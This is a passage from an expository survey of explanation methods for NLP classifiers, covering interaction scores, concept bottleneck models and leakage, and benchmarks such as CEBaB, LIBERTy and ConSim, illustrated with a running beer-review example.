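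*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method, ProxySHAP. It also trains trees to imitate the model, but it calculates the interactions with a formula for which the amount of computation does not grow exponentially with the depth of the trees. In tests across 54 datasets, including text, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX, and it works with more than 1,000 features.

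ProxySHAP can also estimate the trees' errors and correct for them. The correction is noisy for long inputs, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more features, the number of runs must be far greater than *n*^(*k*−1), where *n* is the number of features and *k* is the largest group size scored. For groups of three words in a 145-word review, that means far more than 21,025 runs. Without the correction, the scores are exact for the trees, but their accuracy for the classifier depends on how well the trees imitate it.

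Interaction scores thus supply part of the missing rule, but in a form that is hard to read. ProxySPEX needs about 200 coefficients to explain a review without losing accuracy. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that the top 3 to 5 percent of interactions nearly reproduce a language model's output on all masked versions of an input. Ten words have 1,024 possible combinations, so 5 percent is still about 51 interactions. Kang and colleagues admit that going through interactions by hand can be slow.

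These scores are also difficult to check against human judgement. Sanchez and Yu, who also worked on SPEX, object in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) that the human labels used for SPEX are a flat set, whereas its explanations are combinations. The annotators marked which sentences were necessary, not how they worked together, so agreement with them supports SPEX's choice of sentences but not the interactions it reports.

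### What a top-*k* highlight discards

People often see attribution scores only as highlights of the *k* highest-scoring words. For the beer score, the top two phrases could be the taste, which contributes 2, and the colour, which contributes 1. These add up to the exact total of 3, so the reader can't tell that the smell (+1) and the complaint (−1) also counted but cancelled each other out.

Ranking phrases by the size of their scores, regardless of sign, can be worse. The complaint then ties with the colour and the smell, so the top two phrases could be the taste and the complaint, highlighted alike as if both were praise. Those two phrases alone would give a negative label, so a top-*k* list is not always a sufficient set.

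*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) shows what a cut-off can discard. For comparison with its own method, it uses SHAP to score the words of a prompt that a classifier may consider unsafe. It marks words above a threshold as unsafe and all others as safe, so a word that strongly lowered the "unsafe" probability gets the same mark as one that had no effect. It chooses the threshold whose marks best match the word labels in the development data. This makes the highlights more plausible, but the threshold then reflects the labels rather than what the classifier computed.

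The ranking of words can also be unreliable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of features can be both faithful and stable when the features are strongly correlated, because equally good models may rank them differently. Ratings of a beer's taste and smell are strongly correlated, so retraining a classifier on the same reviews could swap the two aspects in the ranking and change a top-*k* highlight, even if the accuracy stayed the same.

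Very long texts add a practical problem, since the scores spread over so many words that none stands out. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this dilution in *Focus-LIME*. They first use a second model to narrow down the relevant context, then score individual words only within it.

### From words to aspects

Attribution scores, whether for single words or for interactions between words, are not labeled by aspect. Someone who wants to know how much taste affected the prediction has to decide which words are about taste and add up their scores.

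Sundararajan and colleagues did something similar for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46 percent of the prediction score, and all other pairs contributed −3 percent. These totals are informative because chemists already distinguish bonded from unbonded pairs. A beer review has no such established division, so annotators, another model or the reader must group the words.

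Even with a perfect grouping, adding up word scores can favour longer remarks. Suppose a classifier gives a point only if a review contains two particular words about taste and one about colour. Each word has a Shapley value of 1/3, so taste gets 2/3 and colour 1/3. If the program instead treats each remark as one unit, taste and colour get 1/2 each. The equal split is more sensible, because the classifier needs both remarks in full. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the choice of unit, which could be anything from part of a word to a whole document, among the open problems for language models.

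Using remarks as units also makes exact Shapley values much easier to calculate. Four remarks require only 16 runs, few enough to report every interaction as well. But some remarks do not fit under any one aspect, such as the hotel guest's comment that the location mattered more than the noise.

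## Do concept-based explanations give a fuller account?

Attribution methods score words, which someone must then sort into aspects. Concept-based explanations use larger units, such as "taste" or "overpriced". Researchers either look for these concepts inside an existing classifier or build a classifier that must score the concepts before it outputs a label.

### Concept activation vectors

At each layer, a neural network represents a text as a list of numbers, its activations. Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a direction in the space of activations can stand for a concept. To find the direction for "praise of the taste", a researcher:

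1. collects some texts that praise the taste and some that do not;
2. records the network's activations for both groups at one layer;
3. fits a linear classifier that separates the groups, and takes the direction perpendicular to its boundary.

This direction is called the concept activation vector. Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV, measures whether the score for a class would rise or fall if a text's activations moved slightly in that direction. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a vector that is easier to compute, the average activations of texts with the concept minus the average of those without it.

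A person chooses and names TCAV's concepts, and the slopes show whether each concept raises or lowers the class score. But Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) object in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that ten concepts could all get high scores and still explain the predictions poorly. The person choosing the concepts may also test only those they already believe matter, and a slope can miss concepts that matter only in combination.

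### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues therefore measure how much of a model's accuracy remains when a program replaces the text with its concept scores. They split the network at one layer and proceed as follows:

1. Compare the activations of each excerpt with each concept vector (by an inner product) and set low values to 0. The results are the concept scores.
2. Train a small network, *g*, to turn the concept scores back into activations.
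3. Pass these activations through the rest of the original network and count how often it predicts the true label.

The completeness score is

η = (*a*꜀ − *a*ᵣ) / (*a*ₘ − *a*ᵣ)

where *a*꜀ is the accuracy from the concept scores with the best possible *g*, *a*ₘ is the accuracy of the original model, and *a*ᵣ is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 1 means that the concepts recover all of the model's accuracy, and 0 means that they are no better than guessing.

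To test their method, Yeh and colleagues made images of up to 15 shapes, of which only five affected the labels. People who looked at examples of the concepts the method found identified all five shapes. With the other methods, they identified between 2.75 and 3.9 on average.

On IMDB film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness score of 0.97 for a network with 90 percent accuracy, so the concept scores alone gave an accuracy of almost 89 percent. But the concepts are hardly aspects. Two contain criticism, often with words such as "worst" and "not", and two are mostly praise, although Yeh and colleagues think one of these concerns the plot. A single concept, "the reviewer liked the film", might have scored just as well. A score near 1 means that the concepts contain enough information to predict the labels, even if they don't separate the reasons for those labels.

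A score of 1 also does not mean that the two sets of predictions agree. If the model and the concept version are each right 90 percent of the time but make mistakes on different reviews, they disagree on 20 percent of reviews. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) avoids this problem by treating the score as a measure of how well the concepts predict the model's own output.

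The artificial beer classifier shows another weakness. Its rule is A + R + 2T − P ≥ 2. Suppose again that each phrase appears in half of all reviews, independently of the others. Someone who knows only whether a review praises the taste can correctly predict 87.5 percent of the labels, which gives a completeness score of 0.75. Adding the colour, or both the colour and the smell, leaves the score at 0.75. It reaches 1 only with all four concepts. A researcher who added concepts one at a time would see no benefit from the colour and might stop at taste.

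Yeh and colleagues divide the completeness score among the concepts using Shapley values, which they call ConceptSHAP. For the beer classifier, taste gets 0.625, and colour, smell and palate get 0.125 each. The complaint about the palate has the same positive value as two of the compliments, because ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept helps to predict the label, not which label it favours. ConceptSHAP also doesn't show the classifier's rule, since *g* can combine the concepts in any way that works.

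### Concept bottleneck models

In 2020, Koh and colleagues built concepts into the model instead of searching for them afterwards. Their concept bottleneck model has one part that estimates the concepts and another that predicts the label from those estimates alone. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes their example, a model that grades arthritis from images of knees. Someone who disagrees with an estimate can correct it by hand, and the prediction changes without retraining.

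Such models became popular. The survey *What's in the Bottle?* (2026) covers two papers on them from 2020 and 50 from 2025. But training them requires a label for every concept as well as for the final decision, a requirement that *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) lists among the main limitations. For text, researchers increasingly get the concept labels from language models.

*Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) introduced one such model, C3M, which combines concept labels from humans with some from ChatGPT. A concept can have more than two values. For example, "Food" in a restaurant review can be positive, negative or unknown.

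*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) also leaves the choice of concepts to GPT-4. Suppose its Text Bottleneck Model has only the concepts "atmosphere" and "food quality" so far. It gives the same scores to a five-star review and to a three-star review that praises the atmosphere and food but complains about the limited menu. GPT-4 reads pairs like this and proposes a new concept, "menu variety", which the program keeps if it improves the predictions. After 30 rounds, the model has at most 30 concepts.

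For each new text, GPT-4 answers a question about every concept and quotes a supporting snippet. The program converts the answers to +1, −1 or 0, and a linear model adds them up with learned weights. In one example, a restaurant gets positive scores for customer recommendation and menu variety and negative scores for atmosphere and value for money, and the weighted sum comes to three stars.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to work on hundreds of thousands of texts. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, and a smaller model scores how similar each text is to each concept's name. A language model then learns to reproduce these scores, and a linear layer predicts the class from them. The models, called CB-LLMs, have between 208 and 476 concepts.

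Bhan and colleagues consider that too many for a reader. They start with a small set of concepts and train two versions of the model, one with only the concepts and one with an extra connection that carries information around them. While the second does clearly better, the concepts must be missing something, so the program adds more. It stops when the first reaches about 95 percent of the second's performance, and then discards the connection. The result is CT-CBM, where CT stands for "complete textual".

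The table gives the percentage of correct labels. Each row compares a bottleneck model with an unrestricted one: fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for the Text Bottleneck Model, RoBERTa for CB-LLM and BERT for CT-CBM.

| Bottleneck | Task | Concepts | Bottleneck accuracy | Unrestricted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text Bottleneck Model | film reviews | up to 30 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Text Bottleneck Model | news topics | up to 30 | 86.0 | 90.4 |
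| Text Bottleneck Model | fake news | up to 30 | 75.5 | 95.0 |
| CB-LLM | Yelp reviews | 248 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| CB-LLM | news topics | 216 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| CT-CBM | news topics | 12 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| CT-CBM | legal clauses | 13 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| CT-CBM | medical abstracts | 15 | 56.7 | 62.7 |

On reviews, a concept bottleneck reduces accuracy little or not at all. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment divides easily into separate questions, whereas the truth of a claim in fake news may depend on when someone made it. Concept bottleneck models suit decisions such as an overall verdict on a beer.

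### A bottleneck for the beer review

An ideal bottleneck for the copper-coloured beer would have one concept for each of the four phrases and reproduce the classifier's rule. It would show the complaint and each aspect's sign and weight, as an ideal ConRAT would, and it would also name the aspects. No highlight or list of attribution scores does all of this.

However, the bottleneck would not show which words produced each score. A reader who sees a taste score of 1 can't tell whether it came from "tastes superb" or from the model mistaking "a fresh, citrusy smell" for a remark about taste. Highlights do show the words, but not which aspect the model took them to describe.

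The snippets in the Text Bottleneck Model fill part of this gap. But GPT-4 reads the whole review before it gives a score and quotes the text, so the quoted words may not have determined the score. The three-valued scale also loses evidence. In Ludan and colleagues' sample concept, "build quality", a review that mentions both good and bad points gets 0, the same score as a review that never mentions build quality.

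### Missing concepts and leakage

If the researcher forgets to include palate, a classifier that uses only the other three concepts can get at most 87.5 percent of labels right. The copper-coloured beer still gets its positive label, so the reader gets no warning from this review that the explanation leaves out a complaint.

Bhan and colleagues add concepts until accuracy recovers, which is a reasonable remedy but works better for common aspects than for rare ones. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the method can miss an aspect that decides only a few verdicts. It also favors concepts that are easy to detect, and its detection rule marks every concept as present in half of the texts. For a concept that appears in one text out of ten, even a perfect ranking of the texts gives an F1 score of only 0.33, so a rare but serious complaint would be at a disadvantage.

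*AnyBottle* (2026) looks for missing concepts only among texts where the bottleneck and an unrestricted teacher disagree. The finished model uses few concepts when it is confident and more when a text is difficult. This saves the reader time, but for a clearly positive beer review the model might stop before using any concept related to palate.

A bottleneck can also make up for a missing concept by hiding the information in another concept's score. Suppose the model has no palate concept, but lowers its taste score by half a point whenever the reviewer faults the palate:

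T′ = T − P/2

The rule A + R + 2T′ ≥ 2 is then identical to the original one, and the model gets every label right. Because of this effect, which researchers call leakage, the reader would see a taste score of 0.5 for the copper-coloured beer and conclude that the reviewer was lukewarm about a taste they called superb.

Testing the concepts for accuracy would not reveal the problem. T′ is at least 0.5 when the reviewer praises the taste and at most 0 otherwise, so a cut-off of 0.25 detects the praise perfectly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes the same point with an image model that stores the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helps it predict "male".

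The same paper measures leakage by training two simple classifiers, one on the true concept labels and one on the model's concept scores. If the scores predict the final label better than the true concepts do, they must carry information beyond those concepts. In the beer example, the classifier trained on true concepts reaches 87.5 percent accuracy and the one trained on scores reaches 100 percent. The test requires true concept labels, which most text datasets lack. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage about the final label separately from leakage between concepts. *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) measures how much irrelevant concepts contribute to a decision.

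How likely a model is to leak depends on its training. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three procedures from Koh and colleagues' work:

- In independent training, the final classifier learns from the true concept labels.
- In sequential training, it learns from the scores of a concept model that has already finished training.
- In joint training, both parts learn together.

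Joint training, which Bhan and colleagues use, directly rewards the concept model for including extra information about the label. This leakage can also occur in sequential training, because the scores may contain information beyond the concepts. The 2022 paper describes data in which the true concepts contain no information about the final label, but the bottleneck model still predicts it much better than chance. Independent training removes the reward for leaking, but the model then cannot make up for a missing concept.

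For this reason, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that researchers should encourage some leakage. Real sets of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts will be less accurate. The paper argues that the model should also capture *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*), the information that the text *X* provides about the label *Y* beyond the concepts *C*. It calls this leakage benign when the model's other useful properties remain intact. This is a convincing argument about accuracy. But someone who wants to know why the beer got its verdict needs to see the complaint, and it would be better to list the hidden information separately as "other" than to mix it into the taste score.

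### Side channels

Some models have such an entry. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists proposed remedies for leakage, including extra unnamed concepts and a residual stream that carries information around the bottleneck. The risk is that the model comes to rely on these additions instead of the named concepts.

Sun and colleagues ran into this when they extended CB-LLMs to text generation, where a few concepts can't determine the next word. They added a layer of unnamed features and trained it so that a separate classifier could not predict the concepts from it. They then tried to steer the model by setting one concept high and the others to zero. On DBpedia, this produced text of the intended category 76 percent of the time. Without this training, the figure was 21 percent, so the concepts had little control over the output.

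A model can bypass its concepts even without a side channel. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls this the linearity problem. If the concept scores are a linear function of the network's activations and the last layer is also linear, the two steps combine into one linear function of the activations. With enough different concepts, that function can be any linear classifier, and even randomly chosen concepts would give the same accuracy.

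The paper's solution is to add a non-linear layer between the concepts and the classifier. This makes accuracy a better test of whether the concepts are relevant, but the reader loses the simple list of weights. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* criticises non-linear predictors for that reason. CB-LLMs avoid part of the problem by setting negative concept scores to zero, a non-linear step that still leaves a readable sum at the end.

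### Concept labels from language models

A bottleneck trained on a language model's labels can be no more trustworthy than those labels. Ludan and colleagues had crowd workers score texts on the same concepts as GPT-4. Median agreement across concepts was 89 percent for restaurant reviews but 55 percent for fake news. The fake news figure was lower partly because of concepts such as "fact checking", where GPT-4 labeled a text as checkable although it had no access to outside sources.

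Some of the concepts GPT-4 chose were also poor. Three members of Ludan's team reviewed the generated concepts for six datasets and judged that 25 percent repeated others and 15 percent restated the task. "Customer recommendation" was one of the most important concepts for restaurants, but willingness to recommend a restaurant is nearly the verdict itself, as are ConRAT's excerpts about overall impression.

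CB-LLMs have a more serious problem with mixed reviews. Before training, Sun and colleagues correct the automatic concept scores by setting a concept's score to zero if ChatGPT proposed it for a class other than the text's label. "Watery" would presumably be a concept for negative reviews. Because the verdict on the copper-coloured beer was positive, the correction would set the score for "watery" to zero, and the model would be trained as if the review contained no such complaint.

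This correction raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.1 to 98.1 percent, slightly above the unrestricted model. Some of that gain may come from concept scores that indicate the class instead of the concept. Sun and colleagues report that crowd workers found the corrected concepts clear and the explanations better than a rival method's. However, those ratings measure plausibility.

Another of their experiments is closer to a test of faithfulness. When they deleted the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model, its prediction changed from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. In one of these, the customer praised the lobster tails but complained about the price. A separate language model found a clear claim of overpricing in 79 percent of the 2,726 reviews. In the other 564, the concept determined the prediction even though the separate model found no clear complaint about price. That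 model may have missed some complaints, but leakage would produce the same result.

Concept names can also mislead. In one of Bhan and colleagues' examples, changing "Pfizer" to "NVIDIA" and "Celebrex" to "AI" turns a business story into a technology story. CT-CBM's explanation is a shift from "financial terms" to "security and identification methods", but the second name describes the new words poorly. With BERT, CT-CBM's F1 scores for concept detection range from 62 to 93 out of 100. These scores measure agreement with labels from another language model, so they do not show whether a person would agree.

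Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, accept that such labels are unreliable, estimate how uncertain each one is, and use these estimates in training. This should reduce the harm from random mistakes, but it may not help if a language model consistently gives high taste scores to any beer the reviewer liked.

### CLARITY

A model that first selects words and then scores concepts from them could show both the evidence and the aspects. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability*, built such a model, CLARITY, which works in four steps:

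1. A language model such as BERT turns each word into a vector.
2. An extractor selects about 20 percent of the words, preferably in continuous spans.
3. A concept mapper averages the vectors of the selected words and turns the result into concept scores between 0 and 1.
4. A classifier predicts the label from the concept scores.

Training needs only the final labels. The training objective combines the prediction loss with penalties for scattered or overlong rationales, too many active concepts, and similarity between the weights of different concepts.

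CLARITY is about as accurate as an ordinary classifier. With BERT, it gets 79.1 percent of the labels right on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, compared with 78.9 percent for BERT alone. On the news topic, DBpedia and Yelp datasets, their accuracies differ by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The ablations, which use a smaller language model, suggest that texts covering several aspects need more evidence than other texts. On the restaurant reviews, accuracy was 76.8 percent when the extractor selected a tenth of the words, 78.1 percent with a fifth and 78.5 percent with three tenths, but it fell when the extractor selected half. On news topics and film reviews, accuracy was highest with a fifth. Using only the three strongest concepts lowered accuracy on the restaurant reviews from 78.1 to 75.9 percent, while using the top ten lowered it by just 0.2 points.

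As with MARE, the highlights do not contain everything the model used, because BERT reads the whole review before the extractor removes anything. When Bailleux and colleagues gave the model only the highlighted words, its label changed for 8 percent of news articles and 17 percent of restaurant reviews. They attribute 42 percent of these changes to implicit information that the highlights missed.

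An optional skip connection gives the classifier BERT's vector for the whole text alongside the concept scores. With this connection on, the model is no longer a true bottleneck, because information can reach the label without passing through the highlights or the concepts. The accuracy tables do not separate results with and without the connection.

CLARITY learns its concepts from the labels, and they have numbers instead of names. The concepts also do not correspond to aspects. The restaurant reviews are annotated for food, service, ambiance and noise, and Bailleux and colleagues compared the concept scores across these aspects. Concept 12 scored 0.87 or 0.88 for all four, and most other concepts were just as uniform. The researchers conclude that the model may have learned general sentiment.

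The ten most active concepts all switched on in the same 20 examples. The penalty on similar concepts applies to their weights, but concepts with different weights can still respond to the same texts. When the researchers altered individual concepts by hand, the prediction hardly changed in four of five examples. In the fifth, the probability of a positive label was near zero whichever concept they altered. They suggest that the concepts act as a group. If so, a list of individual concepts and their scores explains little.

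Telling the model which aspect to look for did help. Adding a prompt such as "Focus on food quality:" before the review raised accuracy on restaurants from 78.1 to 80.8 percent. The selected words also preserved 90 percent of labels, up from 83 percent. But a person must then supply the aspect, as in models with a labelled rationale for each one.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) puts concept bottlenecks at several layers of a language model to show how evidence is distributed through the network. Showing which words raised a score is a separate problem. For the beer review, a model would have to link "thin and watery in the mouth" to the palate score, and deleting those words should then change that score but not the other three.

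## How do the methods compare when tested on the same decisions?

Researchers usually grade each kind of explanation with its own test. They compare highlights with the words people marked, test attribution scores by deleting the highest-scoring words, and check concepts against concept labels. These tests measure different things, so if a highlight and a concept both get an F1 score of 80, that doesn't mean they are equally good explanations.

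Overlap with human highlights measures plausibility, so a faithful highlight gets a low score if the classifier relied on the wrong aspect. Concept accuracy measures how well a model recognises praise of the taste, but the model may still give that praise the wrong weight in the verdict.

Deletion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness, but they give the classifier texts that no reviewer would write. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this weakness in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly improving a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or its explanations on ordinary test texts. Their method works because complete texts, extracted words and leftover words look different. For example, a classifier could be 90 percent confident about complete reviews and short extracts, but only 50 percent confident about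 any review with gaps in it. Almost any highlight would then get a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a perfect sufficiency of 0. Hsia and colleagues also used explanations that encode the label to get inflated scores on EVAL-X, a pair of metrics meant to catch such explanations.

A fairer comparison tests every method on the same question. Some researchers ask how the classifier's output would change if one aspect of the text changed. Others ask whether an explanation helps someone predict the classifier's next decision.

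### Restaurant reviews with one aspect rewritten

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset for measuring the effect of a single aspect. It began with 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants. Crowd workers rewrote each review to change what it said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, and left everything else as it was. The new remark could be positive or negative, or the worker could remove the aspect. This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five workers then labelled the aspects in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99 percent of the edits, the majority label matched the change the writer was asked to make.

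In a simplified example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and gets four stars. Changing the waiter to friendly raises the rating to five stars, while changing the lobster to terrible lowers it to two.

Anyone can run a classifier on both versions of a review and measure how much its output changes. The table shows how many stars a review gained on average when an aspect changed from negative to positive. The classifier is BERT, trained to predict the overall rating.

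| Aspect | Ratings by people | Ratings by BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT ranks the aspects in the same order as people, but it gives service almost one and a half times as much weight as they do. An explanation that matched people's weights would therefore be wrong about BERT. A single weight for service would also hide the fact that complaints counted for more than praise. Removing a complaint about the service raised BERT's rating by 0.89 stars on average, while removing praise of the service lowered it by 0.45.

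These measurements show each aspect's direction and weight, but they show less about how the classifier combines the aspects, because each edit changes only one. For example, removing one of three compliments cannot distinguish a classifier that needs at least one compliment from a classifier that needs at least two.

### A simple baseline beats most explanation methods

Abraham and colleagues then tested whether explanation methods could predict the measured effects without access to the rewritten review. They compared six methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP. The other four work as follows:

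- CONEXP takes the average difference in output between texts with different values of the aspect.
- S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the aspect labels.
- INLP removes information about the aspect from the classifier's internal representation.
- CausaLM trains a new version of the language model that lacks this information.

The comparison also included a very simple baseline, which picks another real review with the desired combination of aspect labels and takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two reviews.

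The error is the distance between the predicted and the measured change in the classifier's output. Abraham and colleagues calculated the error in three ways, one sensitive to the direction of the change, one to its size and one to both. For BERT, the simple baseline did best overall. INLP matched it on direction, and S-Learner was the only other method to match the best result on any measure.

The methods did not all receive the same information, however. The baseline and S-Learner had information on which change the worker had made and used predicted labels for all four aspects. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, CausaLM and INLP had neither. This may explain part of the poor results of the first three, but INLP still predicted the direction of the effects as well as the baseline did.

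The comparison did not include highlights or word-level attribution scores. Bailleux and colleagues did use the CEBaB reviews to test CLARITY, which combines highlights with concepts, but mainly as a classification task, for which they report its accuracy.

### Rewriting a review or finding a similar one

The baseline's success suggested a more direct approach of producing a good substitute for the rewritten review and running the classifier on it. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) tried two ways of doing this in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*. In one, a language model rewrites the review, changing one aspect and keeping the others fixed. In the other, called matching, a program searches a collection of real reviews for a similar one with the desired value of that aspect.

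The table shows the average error across five classifiers and 24 kinds of change. The last column averages over ten rewritten or matched reviews instead of using one.

| Source of the substitute review | One review | Ten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a small model trained on human rewrites | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with a specially trained similarity measure | 0.52 | 0.46 |
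| Matching on aspect labels, the CEBaB baseline | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value of the aspect | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting was clearly better than matching. Much of the error in matching seems to come from the peculiarities of individual reviews, since ten random reviews did better than one review with the right aspect labels. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster, though, and it becomes very accurate, with an error of 0.09, if the collection happens to contain the human rewrites.

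The winning method answers a precisely defined question by running the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise, instead of producing a highlight or a list of scores. If someone asks whether the complaint about the palate mattered, the program removes the complaint and reports the model's new verdict. The result shows the direction and size of that aspect's effect, but the person has to know which aspect to ask about.

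Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for explanations, called order-faithfulness. If an explanation ranks one change above another, the first change must have the larger effect on the classifier. They prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always meet this standard if the substitute texts give the right output on average, which a language model may not achieve in practice. They also prove that a method that uses only observed data can fail because of a hidden common cause. For example, expensive restaurants may have both better food and quieter rooms.

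### A benchmark that reverses the result

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that CEBaB has become too easy. Its reviews are short, it has only four aspects, and its reference texts depend on how people choose to edit. Instead of using human writers, they explicitly model how a text comes about. In their dataset of job applications, the model specifies how an applicant's gender affects education and work experience, and how these affect the applicant's quality. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from the resulting values, a template and an invented persona.

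To create the counterfactual, the program:

1. keeps the template, the persona and all the random numbers from the original;
2. changes one concept, such as gender;
3. recalculates every concept that depends on it;
4. has GPT-4o write the text again, with its settings fixed so that the same instructions always produce the same text.

The other two datasets are interviews with nurses, used to predict workplace violence, and medical forum posts, used to predict a disease. Each dataset has at least eight concepts, and the texts average more than 300 words.

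Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models, and this time matching did best. Its strongest version measures similarity with a language model trained on the same prediction task. This version had an average error of 0.34, compared with 0.55 for texts rewritten by a language model. It also put 74 percent of the effects in the right order, while rewriting got 49 percent right, about the same as random guessing. Its error was only 0.16 for DeBERTa, a classifier similar to the model it uses to measure similarity, but 0.48 for GPT-4o.

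Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they are good at imitating human editing. In LIBERTy, the rewriting model also has to work out how a change in gender would affect the applicant's education and experience, without knowing the rules that generated the data.

The two benchmarks therefore measure somewhat different effects. For a beer review, CEBaB would measure what the classifier would output if the reviewer had not complained about the palate. LIBERTy would come closer to measuring what it would output if the beer had felt better in the mouth, which might also have changed the remarks about taste. Explaining how the classifier used a particular text requires the kind of measurement CEBaB makes, so the reversal in LIBERTy is not a strong argument against rewriting for that purpose.

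LIBERTy tests ConceptSHAP, its only method that divides credit among concepts, on how it ranks concepts for a whole model. When Qwen-2.5 predicted workplace violence, gender, department and age had the largest effects, but ConceptSHAP ranked gender, race and seniority highest. In the three examples that Toker and colleagues print, every method missed at least one of the most important concepts.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

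An explanation can also be judged by whether it teaches people how a classifier behaves. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, apply this idea to concept-based explanations. Their test has three stages:

1. The reader gets a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
2. The reader studies example texts with the classifier's outputs. Some versions also show which concepts mattered for each example.
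3. The reader predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts, without any explanations.

The last stage leaves out explanations because they could reveal the answer. In the tests of FRESH and ConRAT, by contrast, crowd workers guessed a verdict or an opinion from an extract of the same review. A highlight such as "an absolutely fantastic beer" would do well in those tests, but readers would learn little from it about how the classifier handles other reviews.

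Earlier prediction tests used human readers. ConSim uses language models instead, because a large comparison would need too many participants and superficial details can sway people's answers. Poché and colleagues cite evidence that language models' results correlate with people's, but acknowledge that nobody has proved that people would rank the methods in the same order.

The comparison covered 24,560 versions of the test, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader, on film reviews, short biographies and emotional tweets. The best concepts came from non-negative matrix factorization, which describes a network's activations as sums of recurring patterns. Two other ways of finding concepts, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation.

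Explanations made no clear difference when the classes had their real names. Readers could recognize a surgeon's biography without learning anything about the classifier. Explanations helped only when the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0".

### Attributions and concepts in the same test

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the experiment and added two other kinds of explanation, LIME word scores and short reasons written by a language model. They call the reasons "rationales", but these are new sentences, not highlighted words. This is one of the few experiments to test attributions and concepts on the same classifiers with the same procedure.

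With Qwen-3.5-9B as the reader, concepts and LIME scores both improved predictions by a statistically significant amount, but the gains were small compared with the variation between experiments. Two other language models gave similar results, with the clearest gains from concepts, but the pattern reversed with a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

The readers seem to have relied mostly on their own judgement. The test contains equal numbers of texts that the classifier got right and wrong, so a reader who always gave the correct label would match the classifier half the time. On several datasets, readers who saw no examples or explanations matched it more than 70 percent of the time. They must have shared more than 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes, probably because the same texts misled both.

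The content of the explanations mattered little. In one test, the reader had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another used "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class. Each method got an average score of 0.712.

Hiding the class names created a different problem, because an explanation could then score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately useless explanation whose only concepts were the class names. For example, it might give the concept "surgeon" as the reason the classifier chose "Class_0". This reveals what the label means but not how the classifier decides, yet it beat every real concept method.

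Similar shortcuts would affect a test on product reviews, because most readers can guess without an explanation that the classifier will label a review full of praise as positive. An explanation is more useful when the classifier disagrees with common sense. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes and using tasks that are hard to solve from general knowledge. In their tests, explanations helped most on a dataset of similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

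### Extracted rationales in front of a legal expert

Human rights judgments are a harder test for highlights because a court may have to weigh many facts. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* examines a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The researchers collected 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without, but used only 1,573 of the violation cases in their experiments so the two groups were the same size. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.77.

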